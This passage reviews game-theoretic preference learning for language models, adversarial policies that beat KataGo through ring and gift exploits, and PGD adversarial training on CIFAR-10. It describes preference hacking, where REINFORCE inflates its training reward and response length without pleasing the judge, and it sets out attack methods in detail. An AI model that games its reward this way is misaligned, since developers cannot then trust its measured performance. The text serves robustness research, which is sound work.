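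When a policy maximizes a reward, a pessimistic reward model gives low scores to responses the data doesn't cover, so the policy avoids them. In a preference game, the opponent can still choose such a response. Because that response might beat every other one, the policy can protect itself only by giving the same response.

Gupta and colleagues solve this by forbidding the opponent from using y3, while still allowing the policy to use it. The best policy is then "always y1". It ties with y1 and beats y2, so its guaranteed win rate is 1/2. It has no guarantee against y3, and could lose every comparison with it if raters turn out to strongly prefer y3.

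| Policy | Guaranteed against y1 and y2 | Guaranteed against all three |
|---|---|---|
| Always y1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| y1 and y3 half the time each | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Narrowing the class of opponents makes the guarantee more informative here, because the restricted guarantee uses the data. The unrestricted guarantee, which is 1/4, or 0.5% in the larger example, depends almost entirely on how many responses are unknown and hardly at all on what raters said about the others. Ten times as many comparisons of y1 with y2 wouldn't change it. The restricted guarantee also leads to a policy that more developers would want to deploy, provided they remember that y3 is missing. Someone could still object that the unrestricted guarantee is more honest, since it includes the opponent a developer knows least about.

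### Covered opponents

With three responses, it is easy to say which ones the data covers. For language models, Gupta and colleagues define a covered policy set using the sampling policy, the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, and a number C of at least 1. For any two policies q and q′ in the set and any two preference functions f₁ and f₂ in F,

> the average of (f₁ − f₂)² over pairs drawn from q and q′ ≤ C · the average of (f₁ − f₂)² over pairs drawn from the sampling policy.

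In other words, if the data settles preferences between sampled responses, it also settles them fairly well between the responses of covered policies. (The condition concerns pairs of policies, so strictly speaking more than one set can satisfy it, and a paper that relies on it should say which set it means.)

Their Lemma 3.2 states that the restricted pessimistic policy has a true win rate of at least

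> 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

against every covered policy. Here ε bounds how much any two functions in F disagree, on average, about a pair of sampled responses. The proof needs F to contain the true preferences. It also needs a convex policy class, one in which any mixture of two policies is also available, and neural networks of a fixed size don't generally form such a class. Finally, it leaves out the KL penalties that appear in the objective, so it really concerns the version without them.

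The covered set always includes policies that never make a response more than √C times as likely as the sampling policy does. The table shows the increases this permits when ε is 0.0001. The last column gives the increase per token when it is spread evenly over a response of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

| C | Guaranteed win rate | Largest likelihood ratio, √C | Increase per token |
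|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 1 | 0% |
| 25 | 40% | 5 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% |
| 625 | none | 25 | 1.6% |

If an opponent makes each token of a 200-token response about 1.6% more likely than the sampling policy does, its likelihood ratio passes 25 and the lemma guarantees nothing. A policy that stays within this ratio has a KL divergence of at most log 25, about 3.2, from the sampling policy, far below the 456 that Ye and colleagues measured between two chat models.

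An ε of 0.0001 is also very demanding, because estimating even one evenly split preference with a standard error that small takes about 25 million comparisons. But the lemma is looser than necessary, since its proof only requires a bound on the root-mean-square disagreement, without the factor of 2. If that disagreement is one percentage point, which takes about 2,500 comparisons for a single evenly split pair, the guaranteed win rate is 1/2 − 0.01√C, or 40% at C = 100 and 25% at C = 625. This guarantee is much better, but it doesn't enlarge the class by much, because it falls to zero at a likelihood ratio of 50, which is 2.0% per token instead of 1.6%.

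The covered set can be far larger than these ratios suggest if preferences have a simple structure. Suppose that every function in F depends on a few features of the responses, such as length and politeness, and that the dataset varies these features widely. An opponent with new wording is then covered, because the data is enough to estimate how much each feature matters. Gupta and colleagues derive such a condition for preference functions that are linear in shared features. This larger set depends on the assumption that raters care only about those features. If they also care about something else, F doesn't contain the true preferences and the lemma doesn't apply to any opponent.

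### Why an equilibrium needs more data than a reward

Before this work, theorists had mostly kept the opponent unrestricted and asked what the dataset must contain. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, compare three conditions:

- Single-strategy coverage: the data covers both players' equilibrium strategies, played against each other.
- Unilateral coverage: the data also covers each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the other player could do.
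- Uniform coverage: the data covers every combination of moves.

In reward maximization, the counterpart of single-strategy coverage is data that covers the best policy. This is enough for a pessimistic learner to find that policy, or one about as good, without knowing much about the alternatives. Cui and Du prove that single-strategy coverage is not enough in games, using an example in which each player has two moves. The first player chooses a1 or a2 and wants a high payoff, while the second chooses b1 or b2 and wants a low one. The dataset contains every combination except a2 with b1.

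| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | 0 or 1 (not in the data) | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is a1 against b1 if the missing payoff is 0, and a2 against b2 if it is 1. The dataset contains both combinations, so single-strategy coverage holds in either case, but more data from the same source cannot distinguish the two games. Any strategies an algorithm outputs have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in at least one of the games.

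*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a similar result for preference games, despite their symmetry. Even when the sampling policy covers an equilibrium policy with a coefficient of at most 2, every algorithm has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on one of two problems. On that paper's scale, a gap of 1/8 means some opponent wins about 53% of the time. *REBEL* (2024) also assumes unilateral coverage to extend its analysis from rewards to general preferences, and conjectures that the more general setting requires this stronger condition.

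Unilateral coverage is sufficient for Cui and Du's pessimistic algorithm to approach an equilibrium, at a rate of about 1/√n, where n is the size of the dataset. For preferences, this coverage requires raters to have compared the equilibrium policy's responses with every response an opponent could give. In the example with y3, no policy meets this condition. Gupta and colleagues see no hope of meeting it with language models, because a preference dataset covers only "a tiny sliver" of the possible responses.

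Cui and Du conclude that no weaker assumption is enough, but *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a weaker one for preference games. The duality gap is small if, for every policy, the data covers a response strategy that does nearly as well against that policy as the best response does. The results are compatible because Cui and Du allow any one combination to be missing from the data, including one that a best response needs. In the example with y1, y2 and y3, the weaker condition holds if y1 beats y3, since y1 is then the best response to everything. But nobody can check this from the dataset, because it doesn't compare y1 with y3.

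### Results from 2026

Unilateral coverage remains the standard assumption in newer work. In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) show that the penalty in the KL-regularized game can replace pessimism. Their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and solves the resulting game. The bound on its duality gap shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the amount of data.

Like the guarantee for Nash-MD, this one covers only opponents within the reference policy's support and applies to win rates adjusted for the KL penalties. A smaller penalty weight would bring the adjusted win rates closer to the raw ones, but the constant in the bound grows roughly with the cube of the inverse weight. Halving the weight therefore requires about eight times as much data for the same bound.

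Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because a developer has to know the equilibrium to tell whether the data is good enough to find it. They instead assume that the data covers every deviation by one player while the others follow the reference policy. Developers know the reference policy, so they can estimate this coverage. However, the bound contains a factor of exp(ηm), where η is the inverse of the penalty weight and m is the number of players. With two players and a weight of 0.1, this factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The new condition is easier to check, but the dataset must still include rare responses, because the condition applies to everything the deviating player could do.

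The latest extensions still assume unilateral coverage. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) adapts the assumption to games in which players have private information, and takes the worst case over all deviations in a stated class of feasible policies.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) shows most clearly how allowing an unrestricted opponent weakens the guarantee. Its methods leave a model's weights unchanged. For each prompt, the Best-of-Nash algorithm draws N responses from a base model, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and samples a response from the equilibrium of the resulting game. A faster variant, Nash Mirror Descent, approximates the equilibrium by repeated updates. The paper proves that Best-of-Nash has a duality gap of at most 3εC, where ε now stands for the preference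 model's root-mean-square error on pairs of the base model's responses, and C for the "universal coverage". It also constructs cases in which every algorithm has a gap of at least εC/(2√2), so the bound can't improve by more than a constant factor.

Universal coverage, C, is the maximum over all policies of the average likelihood ratio to the base model. The policy that attains it always gives the base model's rarest response, so C is 1 divided by that response's probability. The gap can't exceed 1, so with an error of one percentage point the bound is informative only if C is below about 33, which requires every possible response to have a probability of at least 3%. Open-ended text falls far short of this. The theorem also requires the number of samples, N, to be at least 4 log(2/ε) · C, so at this error 64 samples are enough only if C is about 3 or less. For maximizing a reward, by contrast,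 Hosseini and colleagues cite an optimal error that grows only with the square root of the coverage of the one policy being compared.

The methods work much better in practice than these numbers suggest. Hosseini and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, drawing 64 responses per prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A language model judged the chosen responses against the datasets' reference answers.

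| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

These gains are large, but each is a gain in win rate against a single fixed opponent, while the theorem concerns the worst of all opponents. On UltraFeedback, even the fixed opponent wins slightly more than half the time. Hosseini and colleagues point out that the methods can only choose among responses the base model is likely to produce, so they can't recover a good response that the model almost never gives.

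### P3O and PRPO

Gupta and colleagues turned their restricted objective into two training algorithms. P3O uses a general preference model, and PRPO uses a reward model with Bradley–Terry preferences. Neither searches over the covered set directly, which would be impractical for a language model. Instead, P3O makes three approximations:

1. A KL penalty on the opponent replaces the covered set. It pulls the opponent towards a mixture of the reference policy and the sampling policy, and a parameter α sets the sampling policy's share.
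2. A moving average of the policy's own earlier versions, mixed with the sampling policy if α is above zero, replaces the search for the worst opponent.
3. A penalty for departing from the best-fitting preference model replaces the set F. The preference model keeps training against the policy, lowering its estimate of the policy's win rate where the data permits.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the KL penalty is a "lossy" substitute. It is lossy because it depends on the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, while coverage depends on the ratio itself. Consider an opponent that assigns half its probability to a response that the sampling policy gives one time in a million. Its KL divergence is only about 6.2, but its average likelihood ratio is about 250,000.

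*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives some evidence that this matters in training. On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter model, it compares DPO, which uses a KL penalty, with a version that also penalizes the ratio itself. At a low penalty weight, DPO's win rate against a baseline fell from 14.7% after one pass through the data to 0.5% after four. The other version stayed between 50% and 53%.

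If a moving average replaces the worst opponent, the lemma no longer applies to the objective. The objective becomes an upper bound on the policy's worst-case performance, so the policy can score well even when that performance is poor.

The first experiment stays close to the theory, with three responses, 500 sampled comparisons, and a search over a grid of policies, opponents and preference functions. The restricted version, with α at 0.1, did well most consistently, especially when the rarely sampled response was bad. When that response was good, methods without pessimism could do better from even a few comparisons. The scoring favoured the restricted version somewhat, because it measured the worst win rate only against responses that the data covered. Gupta and colleagues also used the true preferences to choose the size of F, which a real developer couldn't do.

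The language-model experiments used a 770-million-parameter model trained to summarize Reddit posts and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to act as a helpful assistant. They compared P3O and PRPO with DPO, REINFORCE (a standard reinforcement learning method) and Nash-EMA, a form of Nash learning from Munos and colleagues that also trains the model against an average of its earlier versions. Gemini 1.5 Flash judged each pair of responses in both orders.

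In these runs α was zero, because the reference and sampling policies were similar. Gupta and colleagues note that this makes the objective equivalent to the pessimistic one with no restriction on the opponent's support. The remaining KL weight was 0.00001, so even for an opponent with a divergence of 456, the penalty would be equivalent to less than half a percentage point of win rate. The language-model experiments therefore test pessimism about preferences and provide hardly any evidence about restricting opponents.

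The experiments are fairly encouraging as a test of pessimism. On summarization, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates against the reference policy than the other methods and kept them as training continued, while DPO got worse. REINFORCE scored higher than the pessimistic methods on its own training reward but lower according to the judge, which is what preference hacking looks like. On the assistant task, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote responses 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. REINFORCE formatted nearly all of its responses as lists, and Nash-EMA more than half.

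The reason pessimism helped is less clear. The paper's main text reports that on summarization, REINFORCE stayed closer to the reference policy than P3O and PRPO did, but the corresponding figure's caption reports the opposite.

The results also depend on the judge's instructions. For summaries, the prompt described a rater who prefers "very short and high quality" ones, which favours methods that don't inflate length. On the assistant task, P3O and PRPO did not beat Nash-EMA head to head under the ordinary prompt, but they did much better with a prompt that favoured responses that were not overly verbose. Taking the worst case over F protects a policy against errors about what the original raters wanted, but F may not contain the preferences of a judge with different tastes.

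## Equilibria within a family of neural networks

The convergence theorem for Nash-MD applies to policies in table form, not to neural networks. In a language model, all the probabilities come from one set of weights, so a change that improves one answer alters many others, and the model may be unable to produce some combinations of answers. The policies that a given network can produce form a family. An equilibrium within that family guarantees a win rate of at least one half against the other members, but not against policies outside it.

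### Winners within a named class

The idea of an equilibrium within a stated set of policies is older than chat models. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, considered systems that learn from comparisons, such as a search engine that shows users a mixture of two rankings and observes which one they favour. The engine chooses among a finite set of policies, Π, for example a set of decision trees. Ideally, one policy in Π would beat each of the others, but preferences can be cyclic, so there may be no such policy. Dudík and colleagues therefore defined a von Neumann winner, which is a probability distribution W over the policies in Π such that

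> for every policy q in Π, a policy drawn at random from W has a win rate of at least 1/2 against q.

A von Neumann winner always exists, by the same minimax argument as for Nash learning without a penalty, but with each policy in Π treated as one move. The win probability of an ε-approximate winner may fall short of one half by up to ε/2.

The guarantee depends on Π, the family of policies in the definition. Adding exact copies of a policy to Π does not change the guarantee, which is an advantage over rules that count how many rivals each policy beats. But adding a policy that behaves differently can change it, because the old winner may lose to the new policy. The winner also need not belong to Π. For example, a random choice between two decision trees is not itself a decision tree, so the guarantee applies to a system that stores several trees and picks one at random.

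*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls the same idea a Minimax Winner and applies it to sequences of actions, such as the movements of a simulated robot. Its algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), trains one policy against itself instead of training two rivals. The main theorem assumes a convex and compact class of policies and a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice tends to zero. Under these assumptions, the average of the learner's policies approaches a Minimax Winner of the class.

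Convexity matters because it lets a single policy stand in for a random choice among several. Averaging the probabilities is enough for single responses, but sequences are harder. Suppose one policy goes left twice and another goes right twice. Choosing between them by coin toss never produces left then right, but a policy that tosses a new coin at each step, and can't remember the first toss, does so a quarter of the time. Swamy and colleagues' explicit convergence rate avoids this problem because it applies to a table with a separate entry for every possible history.

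Swamy and colleagues' experiments use yet another class, neural networks that react only to the current state. The reward for each new sequence is its win rate against a queue of the agent's own recent sequences, typically 10 to 100. In one test, with three options and three groups of raters, they could calculate the exact winner, and SPO found it almost exactly. In another, a simulated ant walked around a plane, and each final position lost to positions in the next slice around the circle. They could not calculate the exact winner, but over training the ant swept out full circles, roughly as the winner should. That is encouraging for the average over training, but a single snapshot that always stopped at the same angle would lose to an opponent that stopped slightly farther round.

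*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) converts the search for a von Neumann winner into the search for a Nash equilibrium "under a restricted set of policies". Each player gets an independent copy of the original task and may react only to events in its own copy, not to the other player's moves. Every policy for the original task satisfies this restriction, including those that remember the whole history, so it excludes only opponents who could see the other player's answer before giving their own. The restriction is unrelated to what a neural network can represent.

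### Two prompts

An equilibrium within a family can mean very little, as a small example shows. There are two equally likely prompts and two responses, a and b. Raters always prefer a on the first prompt and b on the second. The family consists of policies whose responses don't depend on the prompt, so each policy answers a with the same probability on both prompts.

Suppose one such policy answers a with probability p and another does so with probability q. The first policy has a win rate of 1/2 + (p − q)/2 on the first prompt and 1/2 − (p − q)/2 on the second, which average to 1/2. All policies in the family therefore tie with one another, and each has zero exploitability within the family.

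A policy outside the family that reads the prompt can answer a on the first prompt and b on the second. Against a policy that answers a with probability p, its win rate is 1 − p/2 on the first prompt and 1/2 + p/2 on the second, which averages to 75% for every p. Every member of the family is an equilibrium strategy, yet each loses three quarters of its comparisons to this policy.

The gap can be larger. If there are ten equally likely prompts and ten responses, where each response beats all the others on a different prompt and responses otherwise tie, the policies that can't read the prompt still tie with each other, but a policy that reads it beats them 95% of the time. In the two-prompt case, even an opponent that identifies the prompt correctly only 60% of the time wins 55% of its comparisons.

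The family in this example is convex, and the minimax theorem applies to it. Every policy in the family is an equilibrium, so training can't fail to find one. The only problem is that the family is small. Comparing its members with each other would never reveal this, because they always tie.

Real language models respond to their prompts, but each makes some distinctions badly or not at all, and a rival with a larger network or different training data may be able to make them.

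### What training a network adds

A family of networks may also lack the mixtures that the minimax theorem requires. In the earlier cycle of A, B and C, each answer loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. If a developer sets a model to always give its most likely response, its family contains only "always A", "always B" and "always C". The best guarantee is then one third, and the family has no equilibrium. Choosing at random among three models would restore the guarantee of one half, but the developer would have to keep all three.

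Even if a family has an equilibrium, training may not find it. For example, suppose a model has a single adjustable weight. It gives brief answers at 0, rambling ones at 1 and thorough ones at 2, and in between it mixes the two nearest styles. Raters prefer brief answers to rambling ones 90% of the time, and thorough answers to either of the others 90% of the time. If the model starts at 0 and trains against a copy of itself, a small step only replaces some brief answers with rambling ones. At 0.1 it wins 46% of the time against the copy at 0, and it wins more than half the time only above 1.5. Training by small steps therefore leaves the model at 0, a local equilibrium, although the same model at 2 would beat it 90% of the time.

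A table doesn't have this problem, because the win rate against a fixed opponent is linear in the table's probabilities. If thorough answers beat the opponent, moving even 1% of the probability to them raises the win rate.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, study training with adjustable weights instead of a table. They keep the KL-regularized game and note that the objective is not convex in the weights, so nobody can guarantee convergence to the global equilibrium without further assumptions. They make five:

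1. A small change in the weights changes the policy by at most a proportional amount.
2. The objective is smooth, so its gradient doesn't change abruptly.
3. The gradient is large whenever the policy is far from equilibrium, up to an error ε_PL. (This is an approximate form of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality.)
4. Any correction after a training step, such as clipping, doesn't make the policy more exploitable.
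5. The estimated gradients have little bias and few extreme values.

The third assumption does most of the work. In symbols, it is

> ‖gradient‖² + ε_PL ≥ 2m · (exploitability in the regularized game),

where m is a positive constant. It rules out points like the one where the brief-answer model gets stuck, at which no small step helps but a distant policy wins easily.

For plain self-play, the theorem also requires a strong enough KL penalty. Tiapkin and colleagues remove this condition by also penalizing departures from the previous round's policy. With high probability, the resulting method reaches a policy whose exploitability in the regularized game is at most of order ε + ε_PL. The number of comparisons it needs grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ when there are many prompts.

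In this theorem the opponent ranges over all policies, not just those the network can express. This is much better than a guarantee within the family, but it still depends on the network's limits through ε_PL. In the two-prompt example, suppose the reference policy picks a and b equally often and the trained network's output can't depend on the prompt. If the network also picks them equally often, its gradient is zero, yet with a small penalty its exploitability is close to 25 percentage points. The third assumption can then hold only if ε_PL is large enough to cover the whole shortfall, so the theorem is true but gives no useful bound.

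Tiapkin and colleagues show that the assumptions hold for a tabular policy with no prompts and for certain well-behaved parameterizations. It is harder to know whether they hold for a language model, because estimating ε_PL directly would require knowing how exploitable the policy is at each point in training, which is what the theorem is supposed to bound.

Their language-model experiment is a narrower test, comparing Nash Prox, the practical version of their method, with three specific models. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model by training small add-on matrices, which restricts the reachable policies further. With a larger Gemma model as judge, Nash Prox beat the starting model 94% of the time and two other preference-trained models 53% and 56% of the time. They left out Nash-MD and another Nash method because the existing implementations were too slow. The result is good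 evidence that Nash Prox is competitive with those three models, but it doesn't measure exploitability, since none of the three was trained to beat Nash Prox.

### Three sets of opponents

"Any policy" can therefore mean all policies, the policies an architecture can express, or only the opponents a policy met in training. The two small examples show that these sets differ. The table gives each policy's lowest win rate against any opponent in the set.

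| Policy | Opponents met in training | Everything the architecture can express | All policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read the prompt | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Stuck at brief answers | 50% | 10% | 10% |

Developers directly observe only the first column. A larger network might improve the first policy, but the second needs different training because its network can already produce the thorough answers.

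*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a finite set Π of policies that contains the reference policy and the equilibrium. It requires training steps to stay inside Π except very near the equilibrium, and it defines the duality gap over Π. The paper proves that a standard iterative method can fail within this class for a very long time. The method collects comparisons of responses from its current policy, so it may never sample the response that an informative opponent would give.

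The number of samples needed can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weight shrinks. With a weight of 0.01, the bound allows for a problem on which the method has at least a 50% chance of making no useful progress through about nine billion samples. With a weight of 0.1, the bound is too weak to matter. To address this, Nan and colleagues train a separate policy to look for opponents that the data represents poorly, and collect comparisons of its responses as well. This brings the training opponents closer to the class in the theorem.

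### Go as a test

The board game Go shows how much these sets can differ in practice. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The game is zero-sum, and its rules define every legal opponent and determine the winner without human raters. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. An idealized form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, and a program at equilibrium cannot be exploited.

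Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second network to exploit it, using KataGo's own architectural improvements. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but could not see the weights. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones.

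The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Their next attacker trained against the patched program and found a deeper weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, the attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer, KataGo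 still lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker is bad enough at Go to lose to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats everyone else, including those amateurs. Some theorists had expected such cycles to fade among very strong players. People can use the attack too. A Go expert among the researchers learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

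The attacker that exploited KataGo's weakness made only legal moves and used a similar kind of network. Self-play had not led KataGo to positions of this kind often enough for it to learn them. Timbers and colleagues found a similar weakness in a replica of AlphaZero. Their trained opponent won 65% of games when the replica examined 800 positions per move.

### Attempts to harden KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the existing attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games when KataGo examined 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened versions of KataGo. The retrained attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of its games against a KataGo examining 4,096 positions per move.

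*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's continued training on ring positions. The second alternated between training an attacker and training the program to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

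The table shows how well new attackers did. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Program attacked | New attacker | Positions the program examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
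| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of defence | separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of defence | separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. The differences between them look minor to people, who can defend against each about equally easily. But a program trained on one variation often failed against the next.

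The nine-round defence comes closest to enlarging the set of opponents faced in training. At ordinary search levels, the final program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. A new attacker, trained without any of the intermediate programs, still learned to beat it using less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. Over the nine rounds, the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defences, so training against many more of them would take a lot of computation.

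The defences helped. The separately trained attacker's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched more, and its training stalled there. But that 4% is only a lower bound on how exploitable the program is. The last attacker in the series won 42% of games against the same program at a much higher level of search, so a developer who had tried only the separately trained attacker would have greatly overestimated the program's robustness.

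Since the vision transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause. They suspect self-play, because a program that trains only against an equally strong opponent that chooses moves the same way may settle into a "local equilibrium". This is plausible, but they don't rule out that deep learning has a more general weakness, or that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or using methods that have approximated equilibria in other large games, such as Stratego.

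### Evidence since then

Later results are less informative about the worst case. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In 24 games that Wang and colleagues had published, the measured probability of a successful attack was 24% for this network and 70% for a purely convolutional one trained on the same human games. The new design seems better at recognizing rings. But the games came from the old attacker, and hardened versions of KataGo had also resisted that attacker before losing to new ones.

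*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. The conditions favoured Shin. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not think during his turns. Shin set out to protect his early lead with strong, ordinary play, so the match shows little about exploitability.

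A month later Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost 0–3 to AI in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs with deliberately chaotic, foolish moves, even after giving the program nine stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks fit what Wang and colleagues found and suggest that the weakness has persisted through several years of hardening. But they are not experimental evidence, and he gave no win rates or program versions.

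### Nobody promised a worst case

One reply to the Go results is that they refute a claim nobody made. KataGo's developers wanted a strong player, and the convergence theorem for idealized self-play doesn't cover the program they built. Wang and colleagues expected weaknesses from the start, because perfect play is unattainable in a game as complex as Go. Tseng and colleagues note that the first programs attacked were not designed to be robust.

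This reply is correct as far as the theorems go, but the attacks undermine the inference that a system is hard to beat because it has beaten every opponent it has met. In Go, 14% of KataGo's training computation was enough to produce an attacker that beats KataGo almost every time, even though the attacker loses to amateurs. Before the experiments, the inference looked reasonable for Go because self-play should have found the easy exploits and trained them away.

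The reply is weaker for the later programs. Their developers knew about the ring attack and trained against it, and Tseng and colleagues set two explicit goals. A program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid, and beating it should take an attacker a lot of computation. None of the three defences met both goals. Language models trained on preferences have had an easier test so far, because in experiments such as those of Tiapkin and colleagues, nobody froze the winning model and trained a rival to beat it.

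## Adversarial training: the permitted attacks and the attacks that were found

KataGo's developer trained it against a known ring attack, and retrained attackers then found variations. Adversarial training, a method from image recognition, searches for new attacks on the model throughout training. The developer must specify in advance which attacks the search may consider, so the comparison class is unusually explicit. A model trained this way can still fail if a real attacker uses an attack outside the permitted set or finds one inside it that the search missed.

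### The min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated defence against such examples as an optimization problem with an attacker inside it. The network's weights, θ, should minimize

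> the average, over images x with correct labels y, of the maximum over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

Here f_θ is the network, and L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The perturbation δ lists the amounts added to the image's pixel values, and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. The objective takes the worst case over perturbations but the average over images, much as preference learning takes the worst case over opponents but the average over prompts. A robust accuracy of 70% therefore means that an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation in S for each image succeeds on 30% of them.

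The usual test is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as horses and ships. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255 (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). S normally contains every perturbation that changes each number by at most 8. Researchers call this an L∞ radius of 8/255, because the L∞ norm of a perturbation is its largest single change. Counting only whole-number changes, S has up to 17^3072 members, or about 10^3780, so nobody can try them all.

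Madry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The version that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for training works as follows:

1. Start from a random perturbation in S.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which tells the attacker whether raising each of the 3,072 numbers slightly would raise or lower the loss.
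3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any number is now more than 8 from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

A number that was originally 100 might start at 103, rise to 105 and 107, and then reach 109, which the projection cuts to 108. After the tenth round, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, then begins the search again on the next batch. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

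### What S leaves out

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees hardly changes what a person sees, but it can turn a black pixel along a sharp edge white. That changes the pixel's value by 255, while S allows a change of at most 8, so S excludes most rotations. It also excludes a sticker on a road sign, which is plainly visible but covers only part of the image.

Measuring the size of a change differently gives a different set of permitted attacks. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, on a scale where each number runs from 0 to 1. This limit lets an attacker change a single number by half its range, which the L∞ limit forbids. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 is allowed under the L∞ limit but has an L2 norm of 1.74. Neither set contains the other, so a guarantee for one doesn't imply a guarantee for the other. Athalye,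 Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other measures. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from an L∞ leaderboard under L2 and L1 limits as well, to find failures that testing under a single norm would miss.

A recent experiment shows how much the choice of attack set can matter. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a verifier network to reject images on which an attacker had fooled another network. They trained it only on PGD attacks with an L∞ radius of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed about 57% of successful attacks of that kind and 95.6% of successful attacks with an L2 limit of 3.0. The results were almost the same on photographs of house numbers. But on STL-10, a third image dataset, it missed 51% of the L∞ attacks and only 38% of the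 L2 attacks.

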